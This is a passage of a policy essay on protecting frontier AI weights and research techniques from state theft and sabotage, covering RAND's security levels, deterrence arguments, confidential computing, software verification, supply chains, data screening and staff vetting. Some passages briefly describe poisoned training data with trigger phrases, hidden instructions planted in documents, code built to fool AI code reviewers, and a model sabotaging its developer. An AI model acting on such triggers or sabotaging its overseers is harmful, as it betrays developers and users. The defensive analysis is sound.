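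The team identified 44 attack vectors against such techniques, six of them new since RAND's work on weights. Twenty experts contributed, and those at the workshop consistently ranked the greatest threat as human intelligence, which includes gathering information from employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. The resulting insight security levels (ISLs) match RAND's five classes of attacker.

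| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private test versions of models, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Informal need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, strict rules on foreign travel |
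| ISL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, housing on site |

Protecting techniques at ISL5 would burden researchers even more than protecting weights at SL5, because good research often combines ideas from several areas. But a developer that protected its weights at SL5 and left its techniques at ISL2 would spend heavily on securing the weights while its employees could still easily reveal the techniques.

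Finally, some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. If a rival can get the same ability for free next year, SL5 protects a lead of months at most.

This objection is largely right for models already on sale, but much weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself. Distillation needs a model's outputs, so a rival with no access to the model cannot distill it. The models that the agencies list as targets, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5, were available to outsiders. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and the Task Force designed its sealed network for using such models internally. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, open models stay close to the frontier partly because of access to released models, so an unreleased model's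 abilities should take longer to reach the public.

Securing weights complements securing techniques because it does some of the groundwork, though far from all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their levels for techniques on top of the levels for weights, partly because a stolen weight file can reveal some of the methods behind it.

The other part of the reply is that a hostile state might want to sabotage or maliciously modify a model as well as steal it, and Nevo's sprint is meant to prevent all three. A hidden change that makes an American military model fail in wartime is just as dangerous even if a similar model is available for download. This argument supports Nevo's plan and the Task Force's draft but not RAND's original SL5, which covers only theft. Even the broader versions do not rule out tampering, because an attacker can poison training data that the developer later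 carries across the air gap.

### The danger of succeeding

Hendrycks and colleagues think a program like this could make the world less safe if it succeeded. In their view, the great powers already face a standoff over AI that resembles nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that got far ahead in AI might gain lasting dominance or lose control of what it had built. Its rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it finished, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider relatively easy. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter any state from trying to get far ahead.

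They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on a developer's staff and messages. The next steps are theft of weights and covert damage to training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. The lower steps currently take little effort. By their account, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

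SL5 is meant to block spying and covert sabotage, the less escalatory options. A rival that could not see into an American project would have to guess how close it was to a dangerous breakthrough, and if it could not secretly corrupt a training run, it would have only more overt options left. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks partly so that states can avoid physical strikes. By their reasoning, a defense against hackers could make physical strikes more tempting.

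"Superintelligence Strategy" cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses to preserve deterrence, as a parallel for AI. It favors "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", meaning hardened data centers. Under a separate heading, "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", it proposes defending against "well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insider threats" and explicitly not against the most capable states. It rejects purging foreign researchers and isolating those who remain as "ineffective, self-destructive, and [likely to] heighten MAIM [mutual assured AI malfunction] escalation risks".

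A related fear is that the owner of a secure model could become too powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could reshape the world on its own terms, and that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Leaks make sole possession harder. If SL5 stopped them, one government or company might hold a decisive technology that no outsider could copy, inspect or disable.

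Both arguments apply most strongly to a single national project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that plan outright. They expect that satellites would spot the site, that a rival could attack it first, and that China would not wait for the result. Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the leading companies is close to the plan they reject. Nevo's plan is less threatening because it would leave development with the companies. But a rival may not be reassured that the plan only creates an option, because a finished, empty site that could go into full operation within six months looks a lot like preparation.

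There are good replies to this argument, though. Stealing a model doesn't disable it, even though Hendrycks and colleagues put theft on the same rung as covert sabotage. The victim's project carries on, and the thief now has a frontier model too. A defense that only prevented copying would leave deterrence largely intact, because rivals could still attack the data center's power and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. This reply is weaker for Nevo's sprint and the Task Force's draft, which are also meant to stop tampering.

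Inspection could provide much of the information that rivals now get by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to demand transparency, and suggest that AI inspectors might one day confirm that a project obeys agreed limits without revealing its secrets. A government would be more willing to admit inspectors to a site if they could not take anything valuable from it. Strong security and stable deterrence can therefore support each other, but only if the program includes inspections, because secrecy alone would make the problem worse.

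Their position on terrorists also fits poorly with tolerating theft by states. They think publicly releasing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a superpower stealing it, because nobody can undo a release. But each state that steals the model creates another copy, protected only by that state's security, and terrorists could then take the model from whichever holder guards it worst.

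Espionage is a poor way to spread power more widely, because a successful theft gives the model to one more intelligence service and nothing to the public. The rules inside the secure site matter more for preventing concentrated power. The commenter who called for SL5 in the 2024 exchange also wanted equally strong protection against unauthorized use within the company. RAND's rule that nobody works alone with the protected system would make it harder for an executive or official to use the model in secret, as long as someone independent controlled the keys and records. If that executive also controlled the guards, the site's security would protect the executive from everyone else.

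### How far the objections reach SL4

The doubts about feasibility apply mainly to SL5. RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 too, but the claim that no system could seriously hinder an attacker was about OC5 operations. SL4 also provides much of the benefit of making theft harder. If it stops a top state's standard operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model. SL5 adds a fair chance that this operation also fails.

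Developers' resistance is also mostly to SL5, because it is the first level to require complete isolation and the strictest supplier rules. SL4 already requires isolated weight storage and bigger sacrifices in productivity than the levels below it. But RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported well-run modern security infrastructure and confidential computing, both of which SL4 requires.

Distillation and leaked techniques are arguments against any program that guards only weights, whether it aims at SL4 or SL5. The deterrence argument also applies to both levels. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop attackers close to RAND's OC3, so roughly SL3 would satisfy them. SL4 would already block most of the routine state espionage on which their standoff depends, so anyone who fully accepts their argument should oppose SL4 too. The worry about concentrated power depends much more on who controls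 the models than on the security level.

RAND's advice on sequence makes the choice less stark than the objections suggest. It generally recommends completing one level before spending on the next, because the cost and effort rise so steeply. But it advises an organization that may need several levels within a few years to start early on the parts of the higher level that take longest. A program that followed this advice would build for SL4 and limit its SL5 spending to early purchases, such as land, shielding and chip features. The doubts about SL5 would then apply only to those purchases, which would cost much less than a complete SL5 site.

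## The technical work that remains

Chip features are the hardest of these early purchases, because no commercial AI chip met the SL5 draft standard when the Task Force published it in March 2026. Developers also need safer software, hardware that nobody has tampered with in transit, and a way to screen incoming data. RAND, Nevo and the Task Force divide this work differently, and none of their plans covers all of it.

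### Keeping weights encrypted as far as the chip

Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, sit inside ordinary servers called hosts. The host's processor sends the accelerator instructions, loads data into its memory, and can normally read that memory. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system can therefore copy the weights without breaking into the accelerator.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even when an intruder fully controls the host. Under their draft, the weights take this path:

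1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the host copies the encrypted file into the accelerator's memory.
2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
3. The accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model.
4. The accelerator encrypts whatever has to leave.
5. The accelerator gives the host access to the encrypted result.

If the accelerator decrypted the weights before cutting off the host, even for a moment, an intruder could read them in the gap.

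The developer also has to know that it is sending the weights to a genuine accelerator, because an attacker could write a program that imitates one and collects them. The manufacturer therefore builds a secret key into each chip, where the host cannot read it. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. Engineers call this key and the hardware around it the root of trust. Before sending any weights, the developer can check the signature to confirm that the chip is real and runs approved firmware. Accelerators that work together check one another in the same way, without relying on their hosts.

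Firmware needs particular care because it enforces all the other protections. The draft requires an accelerator to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if the host has full privileges. The accelerator's hardware must also control memory isolation, so that no host command can switch the isolation off.

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so many accelerators each hold part of it and constantly exchange data. The draft requires encryption on those links as well, so someone who taps a cable learns nothing useful.

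A chip calculates with unencrypted numbers, so the weights must be decrypted before it can use them. An attacker who gets hold of a running chip might read the weights from its memory or its computing cores. Tamper protection is meant to detect such an attempt and, for example, erase the sensitive data before the attacker can read it. The draft applies this protection from design through manufacturing, because someone who alters a chip at the factory can add a hidden entry point that bypasses every other defense.

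### What the chips of 2026 protect

NVIDIA has added some of this protection with each recent generation of chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100, which encrypts data on its way to and from the host but not on the links between accelerators, so chips that shared a model had to send their data through the host to keep it secure. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. NVIDIA says Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, is in full production. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that a Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors.

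Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the weights in the accelerator's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding how weights are laid out in that memory, says they are stored there unencrypted behind access controls, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. Until a test shows otherwise, a developer planning for SL5 should assume that *CloakLM* is right and that anyone who can physically read the memory can therefore get the weights.

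Confidential computing was not ready for production when RAND reported in mid-2024, but it now adds little delay to running a model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the same server of eight B200 accelerators with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed the running of a well-configured model by about 1 to 3 percent. It slowed training by 10 to 13 percent, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between accelerators.

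Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its performance, mostly because every instruction from the host takes at least 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a simplified test, Asad and Grunseid sent an accelerator 181 separate instructions for each step of generating text, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, the penalty fell to 4 percent.

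Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured how much the protection slows computation, not whether it resists attack. They also tested only one server, and they expect traffic between the many servers in a frontier training run to be harder to protect efficiently. The 10 to 13 percent slowdown for training is already about as large as the total slowdown in Aschenbrenner's illustration, even without the delays from air gaps, signed code and supervised access. Engineers also lose some of their usual tools for finding slow code, because NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling in this mode to stop leaks.

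Thiergart and colleagues find three larger gaps in current commercial chips. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Finally, nothing prevents an intruder from combining approved operations to steal the weights.

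Vera Rubin's encrypted connections extend the protected area across the rack's ordinary processors, but they do not make the accelerator secure without those processors. By themselves, they do not close any of these gaps. Before relying on the new racks, a developer would have to find out which component controls memory isolation and what happens when someone opens the case.

### Stopping thefts made of approved steps

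RAND gives a simple example of theft by combination. A function that returns one weight, chosen by its position in the file, looks harmless and might be useful for debugging. But a program can call it once for every position and copy the whole model. Signing the function doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses it exactly as written.

The draft standard offers two possible solutions. One comes from *Ascend-CC*, a research design by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) at Huawei and ETH Zurich. In this design, the model's owner computes a cryptographic code over the complete, ordered list of the model's operations. The host then queues the operations on the accelerator as usual. The accelerator locks the host out and checks the queue against the owner's code before decrypting any weights. If an intruder has reordered the operations or added one that copies weights into the output, the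 check fails and the model does not run.

This design does not rely on the host's processor. The weights stay locked for the whole session, and the accelerator erases each input before the host can use that memory again. The accelerator also blocks debugging commands, since a command that inspects memory would defeat the other protections.

Dhar and colleagues built the system on Huawei's Ascend 910A by changing only its firmware and other software. It slowed Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1 percent in most tests. With a tiny model and very short inputs, the slowdown reached 16 percent because encryption took up more of the total time.

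The experiment is still far from what SL5 needs. Dhar and colleagues ran each model on a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, and they measured only inference, not training. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which an OC5 attacker would certainly try, and their security analysis is informal. Their accelerator's control processor runs a small version of Linux, and a flaw in it could undo the protection.

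An American developer would copy this design rather than buy the Huawei chip. But the developer could not itself add the new checks to an accelerator that accepts only the manufacturer's firmware, so it would have to persuade NVIDIA or another chip maker to add them.

The alternative doesn't need the chip maker. AI software normally runs a long series of kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator. A developer can fuse many kernels into a few large ones, verify that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak weights, and allow only those to run. An intruder then has far fewer pieces to rearrange. Fusing kernels also improves speed because it reduces the number of instructions from the host, which Asad and Grunseid found to be a major source of slowdown.

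Thiergart and colleagues warn that fused kernels may be complicated to build. Someone may have to write and verify new ones whenever researchers change the model's structure. That is manageable for a finished model that runs the same calculation millions of times, but harder for a researcher who studies the model's internals and wants a different calculation every hour. The draft leaves open whether either method can work for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

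Fused kernels also leave the other two gaps open. But they may be the only option for a site that has to be ready in 2028, because a request made now may come too late to change the chips on sale by then. The developer would have to make up for missing tamper protection with guards, shielded racks and a rule that nobody works alone. The Task Force could use its mock data center to test how much protection today's chips provide in such a building.

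### A module that cannot release its weights

RAND's sealed module for AI would run a model and permit limited fine-tuning but never release the weights. It is stricter than either method because hardware would enforce its limits. Under the draft standard, the accelerator runs any properly signed code, so someone who steals the signing key could approve a program that copies the weights. A stolen key could not be used this way against the module, because it would have no circuit for sending weights out.

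Even a module this restricted could leak the weights through fine-tuning, which adjusts them to reduce a score called the loss. An engineer who can choose any formula for the loss and see the resulting number could choose one that reveals the weights a little at a time. RAND therefore wants the hardware to restrict the formula as well as the commands.

RAND expected developers to train a model on an isolated network and load it into modules there. The modules would be the only storage devices allowed to leave, so a company could still sell access to its best model.

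The disadvantage is that a module with fixed functions might not be able to run next year's model if that model's structure has changed. A more flexible module could run more models but would be harder to prove safe. Neither the Task Force's draft nor Nevo's plan includes a project to build this exact device. Nvidia-style confidential computing is a step toward it, but unsolved research problems remain.

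Nevo's plan would fund the underlying research. The National Science Foundation and DARPA would work with AI and chip companies on better confidential computing and on components that resist physical, side-channel and timing attacks. The goal is to reach at least Level 5 on the government's nine-level Technology Readiness scale, which means the components have passed tests in a realistic setting. A chip maker would still have to turn them into a product. The Task Force leaves developers to negotiate with chip makers directly, which is quicker to start but works only if a few customers can get a supplier to design for threats that most buyers never face.

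### Finding and removing software flaws

Leading AI companies' software can run to billions of lines of code, according to Nevo, and one flaw in the wrong place may be enough for an intruder. RAND cites a 2017 study of unknown flaws that exploit developers had found, half of which no one else noticed for at least five years. A top state may have dozens of such flaws at once, so a company can't wait for public reports and patches.

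Even the protected path to the accelerator depends on general-purpose software. Asad and Grunseid traced the encryption between host and accelerator to OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library. In 2024, RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years. Someone has to check which of them were in parts that the accelerator uses, since many may not have been.

Nevo proposes three kinds of software work. One is auditing, for which the NSA and CISA would improve methods of analyzing code and share them with AI companies and large cloud providers. These methods would cover compiled programs as well as source code, and trace dependencies between components. Companies could begin with existing tools, but an audit finds only the flaws that its tools and reviewers can recognize.

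Rewriting software in a safer language can remove whole classes of flaws, including undiscovered ones. Much basic software is written in C, which lets a program accidentally read or overwrite memory outside the area it was given. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, disclosed in 2014, let attackers read a server's memory in this way. Rust, a newer language, blocks most such errors before a program runs. DARPA's TRACTOR program aims to translate C into Rust automatically, and Nevo wants DARPA to expand it and develop ways to replace insecure components with verified ones.

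If a program gives the wrong employee access to the weights, translating it into Rust won't fix that. The translated program also has to behave exactly like the original, including in rare cases that nobody wrote down and that other software may depend on.

Formal verification gives the strongest assurance because it covers every case. Nevo wants a DARPA program dedicated to frontier AI systems, with methods that organizations without specialists can use. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires formal verification only for key hardware.

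The Task Force's first draft has no program for automatically rewriting or formally verifying software. It relies instead on tested and signed code, but a signature proves who approved a program, not that the program is free of flaws. For critical components that a company can't trust, Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development and keeping the source code and tests needed for maintenance.

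Removing software may work better than improving it. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on many other packages. A research lab needs most of those packages, but a site that only runs one kind of model does not. This is another reason to begin with sites for finished models.

### Whether AI can do the proving

AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2026, with the most prominent results in mathematics. The same ability could help verify software, where the main obstacle has been the labor of writing proofs. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, the core of a small operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers completed the original proof in 2009. The proof took around 20 person-years, several times the effort of writing the code.

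At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and a billion lines about 2.3 million. If AI did 99 percent of the work, people would still have to do 23 person-years of work for the million lines and 23,000 for the billion. These figures are crude, since large programs have more interactions to check and AI tools may improve. But they suggest that AI could make it practical to verify the software around the weights long before it could verify everything an AI company runs.

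A proof checker also reduces the need to trust the AI. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of who wrote it. A developer that worries about sabotage by its own model could still use the model to write proofs, as long as people control the specification and the checker.

AI saves the least time on writing the specification. A mathematician can give an AI a conjecture that others stated decades ago, but a security engineer first has to define what it means for a system never to leak weights. If the definition covers a program's output but not its timing, a program proven to meet it can still leak weights through its timing.

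A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which RAND cites as examples, exploited the way modern processors run instructions early to save time. They could extract secrets from programs with no ordinary coding errors. If AI takes over much of the proof-writing, DARPA would do better to spend its money on specifications and accurate models of AI chips than on proof tools for beginners.

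### Knowing where the parts came from

Verified software gives little protection if someone has altered the chip it runs on. Nevo would have the Commerce Department's export control bureau track AI components from the factory to the data center, including the open-source software in them. The bureau would identify parts that only one company makes or that a hostile state could reach, and list alternatives with their cost and performance. It would also map shipping routes and handling, because someone could open a package on the way.

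The government could then publish lists of trusted suppliers, oversee foreign components, pay for domestic production of the most critical parts and perhaps keep a reserve of them. A reserve would make it easier to expand a secure site quickly. Nevo compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, though AI chips become outdated much faster than oil.

The Task Force gives similar work to the developer, which would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continuously and write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. Staff would inspect critical hardware before first use and again from time to time, using X-rays, electrical tests and analysis of materials. They would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

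Testing a sample of chips works well for a fault that every chip shares, but badly against an attacker who alters only a few. If someone has tampered with 10 of 100,000 accelerators and the developer tests 1,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes an altered chip is about 10 percent, and the test still has to detect the alteration. The rest of the design limits the damage, because an altered chip would hold only part of a large model, and that part would still have to get past the cap on outbound data.

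A supplier can have a good reputation and still be unsafe. RAND recounts Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG and weakened the devices it sold. Buying from several suppliers makes this kind of deception harder, but there may be few suppliers of the most advanced AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes have to rely on other safeguards instead.

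A company can begin most of this work now because the inventory, contracts and inspections use established methods. Finding a small, deliberate change inside a modern chip is much harder. Standards for secure hardware are also still developing. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, by Rekhi, Goren and Guo, reports on a January 2026 meeting where participants were still identifying priorities for the semiconductor industry.

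### Screening data from outside

AI developers also import huge amounts of text, code, images and other data, and an attacker can plant harmful material in it. Poisoned training data could make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. An instruction hidden in a document could change what a model does when it later processes that document. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of code written to deceive the AI systems that check other code for flaws, which would help other attacks get past those checks.

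The draft requires automatic screening of everything a model might take in, whatever the format. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The developer keeps examples of attacks to improve its detectors. It also records which detector version screened each item, so that it can rescreen old data when the detectors improve.

The amount of data makes human review difficult. Suppose a developer screens ten billion documents and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. That leaves ten million false alarms. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 83 person-years.

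A more serious weakness is that the draft requires human review only for data that the detector flags or can't process. A good attack is designed to avoid being flagged, so it may never reach a human reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an unsolved research problem and say that the best current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They tell developers to invest in research but don't promise that it will succeed.

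RAND's benchmark includes filters for hostile requests to a model but nothing for training data. Nevo's sprint is meant to prevent tampering, but it has no project on screening outside data. This is the sprint's most important technical omission, because a foreign state could plant data on public websites without breaking into anything.

Screening matters much less for preventing theft than for preventing sabotage. A poisoned model might hide pieces of its weights in its answers, but the cap on outbound data would still limit how fast the weights could leave. A program to protect weights can therefore go ahead while researchers work on detection, but detection has to be a priority if the program promises trustworthy military models.

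Until detection improves, developers can reduce their exposure by importing less data, using data from before they became an obvious target, and limiting what a model can do if it is compromised. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a model trained on less or older data may be less capable.

### Who would do what, and what has to start first

Accelerator features have the longest lead time of any work that can be scheduled. Screening could take longer, but it depends on a research breakthrough that nobody can predict. NSPM-11 allows joint research but does not assign any of the work below to a particular agency.

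| Workstream | RAND's benchmark | Nevo's sprint | Draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Kind of work | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator isolation and encrypted links | Confidential computing, from SL4 | NSF and DARPA fund research | Developers negotiate with chip makers | Engineering | Longest that can be planned: years before the chip is on sale |
| Tamper protection | Tamperproof case for the sealed module | Agencies share methods; CISA or CAISI runs test beds | Chip makers build it in | Engineering, with some research | Same as accelerator isolation |
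| Blocking thefts made of approved steps | Only audited code that cannot output weights | Research on code attestation | Sequence checks or fused kernels | Engineering for finished models; research for training | Years for new firmware checks; probably less for fused kernels |
| Sealed module for weights | Option for serving models | No specific project | Not included | Research | Unknown |
| Code auditing | Company's own team searches for flaws | NSA and CISA develop and share methods | Developers test and sign code | Engineering | Can start now |
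| Rewriting software | In-house software or highly trusted sources | DARPA | Custom versions of critical components | Engineering, with research on automation | Years for large codebases |
| Formal verification | Key hardware | DARPA, for software | Not included | Engineering for small components; research for large systems | Depends on size and on AI tools |
| Supply-chain integrity | Strict vetting and frequent inspection | Commerce Department maps the chain | Developers vet suppliers and inspect parts | Mostly engineering | Must start before ordering hardware |
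| Screening outside data | Filters for hostile requests only | No project | Developers screen data and fund research | Research | No predictable date |

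## What companies cannot do without the state

A rich company can find the money and willing suppliers that most of the unfinished engineering needs, but it cannot buy legal powers or state secrets. SL5 may depend on those powers and secrets for vetting staff, protecting hardware against tampering and signal leakage, testing the finished defenses, and learning what foreign intelligence services are planning. Where a private substitute is good enough, the Task Force can prepare without waiting for a federal program.

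### Vetting the people with access

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position in a company to one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. Each level adds to the one below.

| Tier | Screening | Monitoring | Added obligations |
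|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; new check every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, more frequent checks | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and references | More intensive | Report travel; accept that sensitive actions need two people |
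| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4; new check every 13 months | Close monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the questionnaire that applicants for a federal security clearance fill in. An employer can ask many of the same questions but has much less power to check the answers. Knowingly lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks only the job. Government investigators can also use records that are closed to employers. PolicyRisk, summarizing the federal law on reviews of clearance holders, lists terrorist and criminal watchlists alongside commercial, credit and social media data. A company can buy much of the commercial data, but it has no right to learn from the FBI or CIA that an applicant's business partner is a foreign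 intelligence officer.

Employment law also limits private vetting. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Employers need written consent before they buy a background report, and they may not ask about an applicant's health before making a job offer. They generally may not reject people for their national origin, so a company cannot turn away everyone born in China.

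Some of these laws make exceptions for national security, but the exceptions depend on the government. For example, an employer may reject someone who fails a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order, and federal agencies may give lie-detector tests to contractors' staff who do certain secret work. A company's own SenL-5 "clearance" does not qualify for either exception.

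Nevo describes a hypothetical company with 50 trusted employees, each 98 percent likely to be honest. The draft requires two people for critical operations on weights, so a thief needs two dishonest custodians, and the chance that the company has at least two is 26 percent. If vetting against government records raised each person's reliability to 99.5 percent, that chance would fall to 2.6 percent. These figures assume that employees act independently, so they understate the risk if a foreign service uses its first recruit to find the second. Rotating the pairs would make it harder for two dishonest custodians to work together.

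Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they say private vetting is "inherently limited". They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority.

Classified contracts would let companies get clearances for only some of their staff. According to a RAND guide to federal vetting, a clearance requires a government sponsor and official duties that involve classified information. Guarding a company's unclassified weights would not qualify someone, and people who are not US citizens generally cannot get a clearance at all. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, Congress's watchdog, found significant reliability problems in the data that overseers use to monitor the government's vetting system.

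New legal authority looks more promising. Nevo wants the government to design screening for AI staff, and to change employment law if necessary. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission requires private power companies to vet anyone who enters the protected parts of a reactor site without an escort. The companies arrange psychological assessments and send fingerprints through the commission for an FBI criminal-history check. Most of these workers need no security clearance.

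A similar law could cover weight custodians while leaving them in private jobs. It would have to go beyond criminal records, because a capable foreign service will choose recruits who have none. Federal vetting already has a suitable category. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, national security vetting covers positions that could materially affect national security, whether or not they involve access to classified information. Congress could extend that category to private custodians and let the agencies answer yes or no without revealing their files.

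Researchers without access to the weights could remain under a private vetting system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends clearance-like tiers inside AI companies as well as formal sponsorship for government clearances. For foreign staff, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access which technology and under what conditions. Companies already use these plans to comply with export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. A control plan limits what a spy could access but doesn't identify the spy, so it cannot replace vetting for custodians.

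### Secret defenses for hardware

A company can buy metal shielding and tamper sensors, but it will find it much harder to learn which stray signals the best foreign services can use and which sensors they have learned to defeat. The Task Force's draft cites a TEMPEST test standard whose public version has large parts blacked out.

Nevo wants the government to make anti-tamper and emission-control technology cheap and quick enough for ordinary chip designers to use. The government would license or release its own methods and pay small companies, through existing research grants, to turn them into products.

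The agencies have good reason to hesitate. Anti-tamper methods also protect American weapons that an enemy might capture, and foreign laboratories could obtain and study a method much more easily if it were built into thousands of AI servers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, so a secret circuit might have to be made there.

Developers should also hesitate to install a sealed component from an intelligence agency, because they cannot rule out that the agency can open it. Customers of Crypto AG, an encryption company that the CIA secretly owned, were in the same position.

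Testing would avoid much of this difficulty. A government laboratory could measure a prototype rack and tell the company that the rack leaks at a certain frequency, without explaining how a spy would use the signal. The company would then fix the leak with parts its own engineers can inspect. For shielding, at least, achieving SL5 seems to depend more on the state's knowledge than on its technology. Testing would not help a chip maker that does not know how to detect a new kind of tampering.

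### Testing by state attackers

Nevo would have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would log in with employees' credentials to see what a dishonest insider could do. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart also asked for the intelligence agencies to test companies' defenses, so the coalition and the state-led plan agree on this.

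The main difficulty is that an agency risks losing a secret software flaw every time it uses one in a test. A company that discovers how the testers got in will want to fix the flaw and warn the software's maker, and the agency can then no longer use it against foreign targets. Agencies will be tempted to save their best tools for real operations, so a company could pass the test without facing anything close to an OC5 attack.

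Testers can get around some of this without using up a real zero-day. The company can give them control of one machine, as if they had already exploited a flaw, and they can try to reach the weights from there. RAND's rule that each SL5 layer must hold after all the others fail calls for this kind of test, and skilled private testers could do much of it. Government testers would add knowledge of how top intelligence services combine hacking, burglary and recruitment in one operation.

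One continuous campaign with quarterly reports would imitate an OC5 operation better than separate quarterly exercises. The CIA's role needs legal work too, because the law that created the agency denies it "internal security functions". A company can consent to an attack on its own systems, but it is less clear what the company can permit CIA officers to do to its employees.

Developers also need a right to see the results of security exercises. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and creates voluntary government reviews before release. According to *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, the order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers. Those assessments do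 not test data centers, but a similar rule for security exercises would defeat their purpose, because a developer can't repair a weakness it hasn't been told about.

### Warnings about foreign operations

Companies have no good private substitute for government intelligence about foreign plans. A security company can study attacks on its customers, but it cannot lawfully intercept a foreign service's communications or recruit that service's officers. Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI systems and to send companies regular reports and emergency warnings. Employees who receive threats or notice something suspicious would have a clear way to contact the government.

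Nevo would also speed up clearances for key people in the industry, but the benefit would be limited because the people who have to act on a warning may still be uncleared. If an agency tells a cleared security chief that a foreign service has compromised a supplier, for example, the chief may be unable to explain to uncleared engineers why they have to replace thousands of parts. A warning therefore needs an unclassified version with instructions on what to do, even if it leaves out how the government knows.

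The agencies can produce such versions when they want to. The distillation warning of September 2026, which Townsend (2026) covered in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reached every developer at once. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on handling incidents that involve advanced AI. Public advisories suit broad campaigns such as distillation, but not a planned theft from one company, because the attacker can read them too. To warn that company privately, the agency needs a trusted contact there. *AI Security Priorities* proposes expanding the NSA's AI Security Center to give companies intelligence about insider threats.

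### How far the companies have got

Companies can do a great deal before they need any of this help. The best public estimate of their progress is informal and now a year and a half old. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart based this on working with the companies rather than on an audit, and noted that none of it had been stated publicly.

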